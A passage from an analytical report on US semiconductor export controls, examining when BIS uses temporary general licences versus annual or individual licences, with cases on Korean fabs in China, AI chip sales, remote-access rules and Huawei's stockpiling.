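The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 without settling the matter. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described big disputes over AI chips and export controls.

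BIS could still extend the stay or let the rule return with a new TGL. Restoring the original phase-in would require little more than a new end date in General Order No. 7. That would again protect the allied plant and the joint venture, but it would not help companies that cannot determine who owns their customers.

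## When does the government choose one over other ways of easing a control?

BIS has usually issued a TGL when a new restriction took effect immediately and disrupted companies it could not identify in advance, most of which needed only limited time to adjust. It also had to be willing to let those companies decide for themselves whether they qualified. When BIS knew exactly who needed relief, or when the goods were going to Chinese users, it preferred licences that officials could review. When the need for relief had no foreseeable end, BIS granted it without an end date.

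BIS does not appear to have published criteria for this choice, so these conditions come from comparing its decisions. The ZTE licence fits them poorly. It rewarded cooperation, so BIS knew whom it was helping and put almost no limit on the goods.

### Many shipments to a few known factories

Samsung makes flash memory, the kind used for storage, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, at a plant that BIS still listed under Intel's name in 2025. These factories need a steady supply of American tools, spare parts and software, so their suppliers make many similar shipments. BIS has never used a TGL for them, though they might seem an ideal case for one.

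Until the end of 2025 the factories had validated end-user status, which the Biden administration had broadened in 2023 to cover most American goods, software and technology for making chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of that arrangement on 29 August 2025 in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). BIS called it a loophole because no US-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, objected to loopholes that "put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage". BIS did not accuse the factories of diverting anything in the announcement.

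BIS could have removed that disadvantage with a general licence open to every non-Chinese-owned chip factory in China, including American-owned ones. That would have loosened the controls, but BIS wanted to tighten them. It said that it would license what the former validated end-users needed to run their existing factories, but that it did not intend to license expansion or better technology.

The distinction between maintaining a factory's output and expanding it would be hard to enforce through a TGL. An etching machine has the same export control classification number whether it replaces a worn-out machine or adds capacity. An official reviewing a licence application can ask what the machine is for and refuse the application if it would add capacity. Under a TGL, the supplier would decide whether the sale qualified, probably relying on what the factory said.

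The factories also had less need of a transitional licence because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave them 120 days' notice. It published the withdrawal on 2 September and made it effective on 31 December, so the companies could obtain licences while their old status still applied. BIS had given carriers no notice of the Huawei listing.

#### Annual licences

BIS expected the withdrawal to add about 1,000 applications a year, but the government avoided many of them in late December 2025 by approving shipments of American chipmaking tools to Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese factories for the whole of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that the companies would have to apply again each year from 2027.

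The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had a similar exemption, which ended on the same day, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. IBS Electronics' *U.S. Replaces Open-Ended China Fab Access with Annual Licenses* reports that TSMC said its new annual licence for a factory in Nanjing allowed deliveries of controlled items without a separate licence for each vendor. Samsung and SK hynix did not publish their terms, but if those terms are similar, most of the 1,000 applications probably never reached BIS.

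Like a TGL, an annual licence of this kind has an end date, covers a long series of shipments and spares suppliers from applying for each one. But only the named factory and its suppliers can use it, its terms are normally secret, and BIS can set different terms for each factory.

A large number of shipments is therefore a weak reason for a TGL when they all go to a few factories. The case is stronger when many companies are involved and BIS does not know who they are. In 2022 BIS sent letters to individual companies to help toolmakers with Chinese suppliers, and a year later it replaced the letters with the parts TGL.

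#### What happens in 2027

In the second week of December 2026, the South Korean companies did not yet have their permits for 2027, according to the iNews24 article *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026). The first approvals had also come only days before they were needed, so the delay may mean little. Still, a factory cannot easily plan a year of maintenance and tool purchases when its permit arrives only days before it is needed.

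The secrecy of the terms also makes the policy hard to judge. In October 2026 *Reuters* (2026), Kommersant's Russian summary of a Reuters report, described both companies as modernising their Chinese factories to make more advanced memory chips. Samsung said it was doing this in close cooperation with Washington. Fourteen months earlier, BIS had said that it did not intend to license upgrades. BIS may have relaxed that position, or it may count some modernisation as ordinary upkeep. Outsiders cannot read these licences to find out, as they could with a TGL.

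Meanwhile, Congress was considering a lasting exemption from a different set of restrictions. The MATCH Act, which lawmakers included in the annual defence bill on 8 December, is meant to bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment up to the American level. According to 권's report, the act would exempt existing factories in China whose owners and ultimate parents are based outside China and other countries of concern. Samsung and SK hynix would still need their yearly American permits.

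### AI chips for Chinese customers

The 2023 chip TGL let AI chips pass through China to customers elsewhere. The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 covered chips that would stay in China, and BIS chose to review each application individually.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review only for chips already on sale in the United States. A chip's total processing performance (TPP), the regulations' measure of computing speed, also had to be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X met both performance limits.

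Several of the other conditions would have been hard to check if exporters had judged their own eligibility. The exporter had to show that the sale would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users, as well as keep to the cap on sales to China and have an independent laboratory test samples from every shipment. It also had to list remote users who were in any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose parent company was from one of them.

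BIS could have written these conditions into a TGL and required exporters to keep proof, much as it did for Huawei. But it would then have seen the proof only on request, possibly after the chips were running in a Chinese data centre. With an individual licence, officials see the proof before the chips are exported and can refuse a sale even if it meets every condition.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for chips already abroad, for transfers within China and for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The relief therefore applied only to exports from the United States, where a laboratory could inspect the chips.

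The approved volume was still large. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Part of that period came before the January rule. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips, if any, arrived.

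The choice of tool alone is a poor guide to how much trade the government will permit. Case-by-case review could let far more computing power into China than the chip TGL, which covered hardly any Chinese end users. Case-by-case review also leaves a better record. Congress could publish the approved quantities because companies had to apply, whereas General Order No. 4 required no applications.

### Restrictions the government wants to trade away

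In May 2025 BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, requiring licences for sales to China. The letters took effect immediately and disrupted customers who already depended on the software, so the problem looked similar to the one with Huawei. A TGL could have let existing customers finish current projects or receive bug fixes.

BIS instead withdrew the requirement. In early July the three companies said they could sell to China again, as Washington and Beijing were carrying out a trade agreement that also dealt with Chinese exports of rare earths.

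One practical reason not to use a TGL was that BIS had imposed the restriction by letter on a handful of companies. It could lift the restriction by writing to each of them again, without publishing a general permission.

The other reason was probably diplomatic. A government that has restricted a product to gain bargaining power has little reason to relieve the other side's customers early, since that relief is what it has to offer. Once it has a deal, the other government will usually want the whole restriction lifted. Similarly, BIS first softened the affiliates rule with General Order No. 7, which helped allied countries and joint ventures, and then suspended the whole rule as part of the truce with China.

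BIS therefore does not issue a TGL every time a control takes effect immediately. It seems to use one when it means to keep the restriction but wants to reduce the damage to companies it was not targeting. This is an inference from the timing of the two cases, and BIS has not given it as a reason.

### Relief with no natural end

A TGL suits a company that can solve its problem within a known time, for instance by finding another supplier. In September 2024 BIS had to deal with American quantum computing companies' dependence on foreign scientists, which more time would not solve.

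The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced worldwide licence requirements for several technologies, including quantum computers and gate-all-around transistors. Such requirements can apply even inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on its staff, the EAR treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Without some relief, employers would have needed licences for people already working in their laboratories.

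General Order No. 6, which has no end date, provided that relief. Besides letting companies keep supplying gate-all-around technology to existing projects in A:5 and A:6 countries, it gave two permissions for sharing technology with staff:

- **Gate-all-around technology.** Employers could keep sharing it, including later versions, with employees and contractors from D:1 and D:5 countries who were already employed on 6 September 2024.
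- **Quantum technology.** Employers could share listed quantum software and technology with people from those countries, whenever they were hired.

BIS explained the last permission by noting that temporary residents earned more than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded in the United States, and that companies worldwide were competing for a small number of experts. It wrote that the hardship of a licence requirement "would be devastating" to progress in the field. The United States could not train enough quantum physicists in two years, which may be long enough for a toolmaker to find a new supplier of gas panels.

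The two permissions for gate-all-around technology are closer to a temporary general licence. They have no end date but cover only people and projects that started before a set date, so fewer should qualify as staff leave and old work finishes. But the permission for existing staff covers future versions of the technology, and an engineer hired in 2024 could use it for an entire career.

BIS used reporting as a safeguard instead of an end date. For quantum technology, employers had to report each year roughly the information they would have put in a licence application, starting 60 days after the rule. They also had to tell BIS within 30 days when a covered employee left. If a report worried officials, BIS could require a licence for that person's continued access. BIS argued that companies had a strong interest in protecting semiconductor technology themselves, as it is generally proprietary.

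That argument has limits, because a company that wants to keep secrets from competitors may still misjudge which employees are a risk, and it has a commercial reason to keep talented ones. Still, the reports gave BIS information it did not routinely get under the chip TGL. BIS also asked the public what would happen if it removed the quantum permission, so it had not committed to keeping the permission, even though it had set no end date.

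In the same rule, BIS dealt with a simpler problem by delaying compliance. Companies sending certain quantum items to countries in group A:1, many of them US allies, did not have to comply with the new requirements for 60 days. BIS explained that this gave them time to apply for licences or set up internal procedures. For countries with equivalent controls of their own, where the reason for relief was likely to last, BIS created a standing licence exception.

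The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also give companies more time by moving a deadline in an existing rule. Chip designers that want approved status, which makes it easier for foundries to deal with them, originally had to apply by April 2026. That month BIS moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. Applicants who meet it may count as authorised designers for 180 days afterwards. For a designer waiting for approval, this has about the same effect as an extended temporary general licence, and BIS had to change only the date.

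### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule of 19 November 2026 met several of the conditions for a TGL. It took effect on publication, disrupted existing business, and applied to companies in many countries. However, BIS eased the transition by means other than a TGL.

BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced AI chips could therefore rent them in a country such as Malaysia, and data centres built businesses on such rentals.

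The new licence requirement for chips going to such data centres applies if the supplier knows that the centre will provide companies from Macau or a D:5 country with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 570 chips at the performance ceiling in the January rule. Morrison Foerster noted that linked data centres count together, so an operator may not be able to stay under the threshold by dividing the work between buildings.

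Data centres that already provided this much computing power got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Goods already on their way could qualify for a 30-day savings clause. The table compares both with the chip TGL.

| | 90-day window | 30-day savings clause | Chip TGL of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Services to D:5 or Macau companies that began before the rule | Qualifying goods already en route | Manufacturing and distribution for permitted customers |
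| Can the company start new shipments under it? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the company have to apply? | Yes, to continue after the window | No | No |
| What follows the end date? | Without a licence, "future export restrictions" | Late arrivals lose its protection | New transactions need a licence again |

Straits Compute, an invented Malaysian company, runs a data centre in Johor. In October 2026 it began renting 1,000 chips, each rated at 15,000 TPP, to a company from Hangzhou. The total of 15 million TPP is above the threshold. Straits has ordered a second batch of chips, which is at sea on 19 November, and plans to order a third in December.

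The 90-day window covers the existing rental, so Straits has until 17 February to obtain a licence. The batch at sea can still arrive if it meets the conditions of the savings clause. The third batch needs a licence before it leaves. If BIS had issued a TGL for existing data-centre customers, Straits could have received the third batch without applying for a licence, as long as the chips arrived before the TGL expired.

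Straits could also fall below the threshold by reducing the rental to 700 chips, or 10.5 million TPP. The third batch would still need a licence, because the rule separately requires one for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries.

The window also gives data centres less certainty than a TGL. A TGL authorises the transactions it describes, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) framed the window as a deadline after which data centres without a licence could face restrictions. Morrison Foerster found the window's scope unclear in places and called some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable. A data centre that applies may therefore have to describe past business that BIS now regards with suspicion.

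#### Why there was no general licence

The rule amended ten parts of the EAR but not part 736, which contains BIS's General Orders, so it added no TGL of the kind BIS used for chip supply chains. BIS had apparently announced no further relief by early December.

The most likely reason is that the companies with the most urgent problem were also the ones BIS was targeting. Carriers with Huawei equipment were not the target of the case against Huawei, whereas a data centre renting hundreds of advanced chips to a Chinese company provides the very access that BIS wants to review. Officials learn who the customer is from a licence application, which they would not have done under a TGL.

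BIS gave lasting relief to companies it was less worried about. The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to buyers with a US headquarters or parent if the exporter reports the sales. The remote-access control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. Many assembly plants in Malaysia and Singapore could use the licence exception for chip manufacturing.

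Those choices left out some buyers that a TGL might have helped, such as a Malaysian university with no Chinese customers. The university cannot use the exclusion for US companies, and the 90-day window does not help it. Unless another exception applies, it needs a licence for any advanced chips that were not already on their way. A short TGL for such buyers would have fitted BIS's earlier practice, but it might have prompted a rush of orders through countries that BIS had just singled out for diversion risk.

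The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have made these choices alone. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The usual explanation, that BIS picks a tool to suit its own administrative needs, may therefore be weaker here.

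### How much does a shortage of officials matter?

A general licence is more useful when applications are slow, because it doesn't require one. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck at BIS, and an official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years. The public evidence from late 2026 is mostly individual cases, such as the missing permits for Samsung and SK hynix, so it is hard to tell whether the general backlog has grown or shrunk since the Reuters report.

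BIS's own estimates cover only the time it takes to fill in the forms, not the wait for a decision. That wait can be expensive because a company often cannot apply early. Applications for the most powerful AI chips must include a purchase order or similar contract, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The order can be conditional on BIS's approval, but the seller still has to find a customer willing to sign without knowing when the chips will arrive.

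Yet a shortage of officials does not explain BIS's choices well. BIS expected the withdrawal of validated end-user status, the affiliates rule and the January 2026 rule to bring more licence applications, but it went ahead with all three. It seems to accept the extra work when it wants control over the result, and then sometimes reduces that work by giving one company a broad licence.

A delay can also be a way of refusing. SK hynix wanted American equipment to expand its factory in Dalian, partly to help pay for two flash memory plants in New York State. Its US subsidiary Solidigm dropped the $45 billion New York plan in December 2026 while the Dalian approvals were stalled, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. The state governor's office blamed the federal government for failing to remove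 the obstacles. But BIS had said in August 2025 that it did not intend to license expansion in China. If that was still its policy, BIS would only have refused faster with more licensing officers, and it would not have issued a TGL covering the same equipment.

The speed of review matters more directly for data centres using the November window, because they must *obtain* a licence by 17 February, not just apply for one. BIS has promised to consider these applications case by case, which takes longer than applying a fixed presumption. If Straits Compute applies in December and BIS has not answered by the deadline, the company will have to stop the service or risk restrictions because of a delay it did not cause. A TGL would have avoided this risk, since its protection does not depend on how quickly officials work.

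## What do these licences protect, and what do they let through?

Sudden chip controls stopped work that BIS had not meant to stop. TGLs spared some companies that disruption, but probably not many, because few seem to have used the chip TGLs. There is even less evidence that TGLs let much through to China. Huawei built up large stocks of chips in 2019 and 2020, and China has since bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of chipmaking tools, but nearly all of those goods moved without a TGL.

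### What companies told BIS

One company told BIS that the October 2022 rule threatened its existence. It depended on exporting parts, software and technology to China to make crystal pullers, the machines that grow the silicon ingots that are cut into wafers. Its engineers had been advised to stop all work, and its supply-chain staff had nothing to do because exports were on hold. The first TGL did not cover these exports, because it applied only to AI chips and related items. BIS answered that it had authorised some transactions of this kind by letter, but that confidentiality rules barred it from saying whether this company had received one.

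Other companies stopped work they could have continued. BIS wrote that it regretted this and encouraged companies to ask it what the controls covered. A TGL is little help to a company that has misread a control, since the company may misread the TGL too.

Trade associations complained that the two TGLs BIS issued in October 2023 were too narrow and hard to use. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents most of the US chip industry, pointed out that the parts TGL covered fewer items than the private letters it replaced, and asked BIS to add certain goods controlled for national security and regional stability reasons. In its *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023, but evidently from January 2024, since it responds to the October 2023 rules), the US-China Business Council objected that companies could not use the TGL to send spare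 parts to a depot or to service products.

A different problem with the chip TGL was that it depended on who and where the final user was, which a chip designer at the start of a supply chain often does not know. The designer may send its chips to a contract manufacturer, which builds them into servers and sells the servers to distributors, who sell them to their own customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked what BIS expected of an exporter in that position. Both associations also asked whether companies could use the new TGL to resume work they had stopped when the old one lapsed.

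These complaints may help explain why BIS expected only 11 companies to keep records under the parts TGL. Large-scale leakage through the TGLs also seems less likely, because the companies most eager to use them found that the licences did not fit much of their ordinary business.

The associations did value the fact that anyone can read a TGL. In 2022 BIS reportedly gave four foreign-owned chip factories in China private one-year permissions. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) asked BIS to replace these with a public TGL lasting at least two years. It argued that suppliers could not tell from private letters what they were allowed to ship, and that chip companies plan several years ahead. BIS agreed that companies needed longer authorisations but never issued a TGL for those factories.

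Trade associations have an interest in describing controls as harmful. Lim (2025), in *The U.S.’s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington’s chip war*, wrote that the industry's earlier warnings "rang hollow" because the AI boom kept pushing its revenue to new records, although toolmakers' results in early 2025 suggested that the controls were starting to hurt. But record revenue does not disprove the narrower claim about supply chains, because a toolmaker with record sales can still be unable to finish a machine when one panel is stuck in Wuxi.

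### Did toolmakers leave their Chinese suppliers?

BIS intended the parts TGL to give toolmakers time to find suppliers outside China. In late 2024, about a year after it began, Applied Materials and Lam Research, two of the largest American toolmakers, were looking for them. Both had verbally told their suppliers to replace certain Chinese components and not to have Chinese investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Quartz. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that suppliers would struggle to find parts elsewhere at comparable prices.

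The timing fits what BIS wanted, but the instructions went further than the TGL required. The TGL did not exclude Chinese-owned workshops, so a toolmaker worried only about the licence's end date would have had no reason to object to Chinese shareholders in a supplier based in a third country. Applied Materials and Lam were probably preparing for stricter rules. In its public reply, Applied Materials said that it looked for alternative suppliers to keep components available, and Lam said that it complied with export controls.

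By 2026 a similar shift was under way in South Korea. Citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, TrendForce reported that Chinese suppliers were gradually losing business in parts of the equipment supply chain, and that this was spreading to components. Mattson, a Chinese-owned toolmaker based in California, had lost ground in new installations at Samsung and SK hynix. According to some assessments, the causes were its performance and prices, while industry observers thought the risk of US regulation had also contributed.

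American toolmakers have also expanded production in Malaysia and Singapore, but this is weak evidence that they left China. A new factory in Malaysia may still buy its gas panels from Wuxi. In KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, republished from Nikkei Asia, Needham analyst Charles Shi attributed the expansion to demand from customers outside the United States. He said Lam was building in Malaysia because its American factories could not meet growing demand.

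Some companies wanted to keep their Chinese suppliers. The US-China Business Council called the parts TGL's two-year term generous but asked BIS to replace the TGL with a permanent licence exception with the same conditions. A company about to leave China would have had little use for a permanent exception, although it might have wanted one as a safeguard.

The end of General Order No. 4 could provide a better test. The order was no longer in the regulations from 1 January 2026, so toolmakers that still relied on Chinese workshops for work covered by § 744.23(a)(4) had to apply for licences, change suppliers or stop. A jump in applications that month would suggest that many had not moved the work elsewhere. BIS does not appear to have published the number of applications.

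### Huawei's stockpile

Huawei began stockpiling before BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, and so before it had a TGL. According to Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?*, which draws on Nikkei's reporting, the company started at the end of 2018, after Canada arrested its chief financial officer. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the US threat to cut off ZTE earlier that year had given every large Chinese electronics importer a reason to stock up. PhoneArena's *Huawei built up a year's worth of chip inventory expecting a ban* reports that the brokerage CLSA estimated Huawei's buying added 8 percent to the chip industry's revenue growth in the first quarter of 2019. Most of these purchases would have needed no licence because Huawei was not yet listed.

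The most widely quoted figure for Huawei's stockpiling covers all of 2019. Gizmochina reported that the company spent 167.7 billion yuan ($23.45 billion) on stockpiling that year, 73 percent more than in 2018. The figure is probably the value of Huawei's entire inventory at the end of the year, including finished products, rather than its spending on stockpiling. If so, the inventory grew by about 71 billion yuan (roughly $10 billion). That is still a large increase, but it includes goods from every country and goods bought before the listing.

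Huawei's stockpile included enough of the most essential American chips to last 18 months to two years. These were mainly Intel server processors and programmable chips from Xilinx. Huawei could buy them freely until 16 May 2019. After that, the TGL did not cover chips for new servers, so any that Huawei still bought lawfully came by another route.

Taiwan's TSMC made the chips that Huawei designed for its 5G base stations. It began increasing output in late 2019, according to TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020), and the stock was expected to keep Chinese carriers supplied through at least 2021. Air Freight News' *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling chips needed for China 5G* put the total at more than 2 million units. Stockpiling suits base stations better than phones because operators replace base stations less often, a Gartner analyst told Caixin Global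 (2020).

For most of that period, a chip made in Taiwan with little American content needed no US licence. When BIS restricted these shipments in May 2020, it included a savings clause that allowed chips already in production to be shipped to Huawei until mid-September. Unlike the TGL, this clause let Huawei, the target of the restriction, receive new chips for four more months. When BIS tightened the rule again in August, SEMI, a trade association for chip equipment and materials companies, asked for a 120-day savings clause for goods already in production.

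Some of the stockpile could still have come through the TGL. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Temporarily Eases Trade Restrictions on Huawei* warned in 2019 that the licence, as written, could let Huawei build up a substantial inventory of US products. The first version set no limit on quantity. Carriers need to keep spare parts, and a spare chip for an old base station may work just as well in a new one.

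An exporter that knowingly supplied parts for new products broke the law. Huawei could have lied about what it needed, but the published accounts of its stockpile describe server processors, memory and chips for new base stations, and none mentions hoarded spare parts.

The TGL may have helped Huawei indirectly. Carriers that could keep their networks running had less reason to drop the company, and their payments helped fund its chip purchases. Fortune (2021) reported that the rush for chips cut Huawei's cash flow by 61.5 percent in 2020, to $5.4 billion. Nobody seems to have estimated how much business the TGL preserved, so the size of this effect is unknown.

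ZTE's broader licence gave it a much better opportunity to stockpile, but BIS published no trade figures for that licence either.

### China's imports of chipmaking tools

Chinese chip factories have repeatedly rushed to buy foreign tools before new restrictions. Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions* reported imports of $4.3 billion in October 2023. The article gives the increase on the year before as $2.4 billion, but the 80 percent in its headline fits only if $2.4 billion was the earlier total. Part of the wider surge was in purchases from the Dutch company ASML. An economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* attributed it to a buying spree before new export controls took effect.

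The table combines that monthly figure with Nikkei's analysis of Chinese customs data up to 2025. Customs statistics record where a tool was shipped from but not what permission it needed, so the last column is inferred from the rules.

| Shipped from | China's imports of chipmaking tools | How most of them probably moved |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, October 2023 | $4.3 billion | Under each exporting country's rules; the parts TGL had not yet begun |
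| Singapore, 2025 | $5.7 billion, up more than 17 percent | Without a licence for many older types of tool; otherwise under individual licences or validated end-user status |
| Malaysia, 2025 | $3.4 billion, more than double the 2024 figure | As for Singapore |
| United States, 2025 | About $2 billion, down more than 34 percent | As for Singapore |
| Japan, 2020 to 2025 | More than $42 billion | Under Japanese rules, and US rules where they applied |
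| Netherlands, 2020 to 2025 | $35 billion | Under Dutch rules, and US rules where they applied |

The figure for the United States greatly understates what American companies sold. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. More than a third of that evidently came from services or from goods shipped from countries other than the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. Direct American shipments fell to their lowest level since 2017, while China remained one of these companies' largest markets.

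The chip TGL cannot explain these imports because it did not cover chipmaking tools. The parts TGL covered goods sent to China for making tools and their components, not finished tools sold to Chinese chip factories. If Brandsma, the invented Dutch toolmaker, had American valves sent to its workshop in Wuxi, the statistics would have recorded them as valves, and the finished panels would have left China. The import figures might include some testing equipment that workshops received under the parts TGL, but its share would be tiny.

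According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, BIS confirmed in December 2023 that American and allied toolmakers could use the parts TGL to upgrade their tools already in China. The association supported this and wanted a permanent exemption, arguing that toolmakers could have exported the upgraded tools without a licence anyway and that the upgrades did not help China develop its own tools. Even so, an upgrade can make a Chinese chip factory more productive. The TGL did not permit upgrades for a known prohibited use, such as making advanced chips. There are no public figures for how many upgrades companies made under it.

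Most surges happen simply because buyers expect a restriction and stock up before it takes effect. The chip TGLs began only once a restriction was in force or about to start, and they mostly excluded Chinese customers. A delayed start date or an exemption for orders already in production gives the targeted buyer more room to stock up than these TGLs did.

Imports now appear to be levelling off. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found in March that they were still growing, but more slowly. Tom's Hardware reported that ASML expected China's share of its revenue to fall from 29.1 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026, and that Tokyo Electron expected a drop from more than 40 percent to about 35 percent. The parts TGL ended at around the same time, but it had too little to do with finished tools to have caused the slowdown.

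### What a Chinese workshop learns

A workshop that makes gas panels for Brandsma learns how clean the pipes must be, how tightly the joints must fit and how a demanding customer tests the result. BIS barred Chinese companies from directing work under the parts TGL, but it could not stop the workshop from then using those skills for a toolmaker in Shanghai.

Components are a weak point for Chinese toolmakers. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that controls on equipment and its parts were "central" to countering China's plans for advanced chip production. Alex Rubin, a former CIA analyst, made a similar argument to Nikkei, comparing Chinese chip tools with the C919 airliner, which China assembles from many American and European parts. If Chinese workshops learn to make the components, foreign governments lose the leverage they have from restricting the supply.

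The Semiconductor Industry Association, while arguing against broad controls, wrote that a company that starts with simple products for its home market may use what it learns to "bootstrap" itself into more advanced ones. It thought this was usually slow, because the leading companies keep moving ahead and the investment needed is daunting. Controls on less advanced goods could speed it up by leaving Chinese suppliers with a bigger market, and so a reason to invest more.

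For the parts TGL, this argument supports letting the workshop keep its foreign customers. If Brandsma stops ordering, the workshop will have trained staff, idle machines and a strong reason to seek work from a Chinese toolmaker. Chinese toolmakers have plenty of work to offer. Naura, the largest, had revenue of 27.14 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, about four and a half times its revenue for all of 2020. Piotech's annual revenue grew about thirteenfold over five years.

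Foreign companies can also sell Chinese toolmakers parts that American companies may not. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei that European and Japanese suppliers could replace many of the American parts denied to Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List. US rules cover some indirect sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security has clarified that an American part meant for a Chinese-designed tool needs a licence from the start, even if it first goes into something else. But this does not stop a Japanese company from selling a valve that falls outside US rules.

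The growth of Chinese toolmakers weakens both arguments about the TGL. Demand is rising so fast that a capable workshop can probably find Chinese customers whether or not Brandsma keeps ordering, so cutting the workshop off does not create much new supply for those customers. Brandsma's orders take up some of the workshop's capacity, but a growing workshop can add more.

How much the TGL added to a Chinese workshop's skills depends on when the workshop began supplying foreign toolmakers. One that had done so for ten years before 2022 would already have learned most of what it could from routine orders, and two more years would have added little. A new supplier, or an old one given a harder component to make, could have learned much more. The TGL allowed both, and BIS did not require companies to report which suppliers were new. The effect was probably small, because few companies seem to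 have used the licence and the larger toolmakers were already looking for suppliers elsewhere. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know what the workshops sold to Chinese toolmakers before and after each foreign contract.

### Do gaps and delays speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking tools long before the United States restricted them. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a Chinese plan from September 2015. The plan called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90-to-32-nanometre chips, an older generation, before 2020. Some of the later growth in Chinese toolmaking would therefore have happened without controls.

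The controls appear to have accelerated China's shift to domestic chips and tools. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes Chinese customers as slow to adopt the more advanced domestic products under the original localisation programme, but finds signs of a major shift towards domestic sources after the controls began. Domestically made chips still met only about 30 percent of Chinese demand in 2025. According to the paper, there are no comprehensive data on the pace of the change, so it relies on indicators such as these.

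Tom's Hardware puts the domestic share of chipmaking tools above 30 percent. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that local companies won 47.25 percent of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders from January to August 2023. The association gave no share for earlier years, so that number alone does not show an increase. It also predates the parts TGL, so it cannot be used to measure that licence's effect.

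None of these figures separates the effect of a gap or delay from the effect of the controls as a whole. To do that, a researcher would have to compare similar products, some cut off at once and others after a delay, and track how quickly Chinese buyers switched to local versions of each.

Continued access to foreign tools could, in principle, either hinder or help China's chip industry. While a Chinese factory can still buy a better foreign tool, the local toolmaker loses a sale and the chance to improve its product in a working factory. But the foreign tool lets the factory produce more chips, and a buyer who expects to lose that access will prepare for it. Industry executives told Nikkei that Chinese chipmakers were buying foreign tools while they could and developing domestic replacements. One said they even took consumable parts from one machine to repair others.

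Cutting off a factory abruptly has equally uncertain results. In 2026 the US government ordered toolmakers to halt some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* reported that this could cost American suppliers billions of dollars and slow China's chipmaking drive. It also reported that Hua Hong might be able to buy replacements from foreign or Chinese companies. If it buys Chinese tools, the order will have delayed one factory but also given Chinese toolmakers a customer.

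Most of this evidence concerns sales of tools to Chinese chip factories, which the chip supply-chain TGLs hardly affected. It is therefore much more relevant to export controls in general, and to gaps such as the delay in Dutch and Japanese restrictions, than to TGLs.

One form of substitution does depend on how long a permission lasts. A foreign company that fears losing access to American parts may redesign its product without them, even if it can buy them legally today. In a 2023 survey by the US-China Business Council, 51 percent of its members had lost sales because customers doubted that supplies would continue, and 34 percent had seen changes in suppliers or sourcing. The council attributed these results to trade tensions in general and said export controls were only part of the cause. But its technology members also reported losing sales because customers expected controls that BIS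 never imposed.

A TGL that BIS might not renew leaves a customer with the same doubt. A licence that ends in 90 days, as Huawei's first one did, is of little use to an engineer choosing parts for a machine that will stay in production for ten years. A two-year licence is somewhat better. The permanent exception that the council proposed would remove the doubt, but it would also remove the deadline that was supposed to make toolmakers leave their Chinese suppliers.

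In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked the Commerce Department to assess whether its past chip restrictions had achieved their aims and how far foreign customers had replaced American technology. For the chip TGLs, the department could start with export declarations filed under code C65. A table of those shipments by year, product and recipient would show at least part of what the licences let through.

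## Do they stay temporary, and who checks them?

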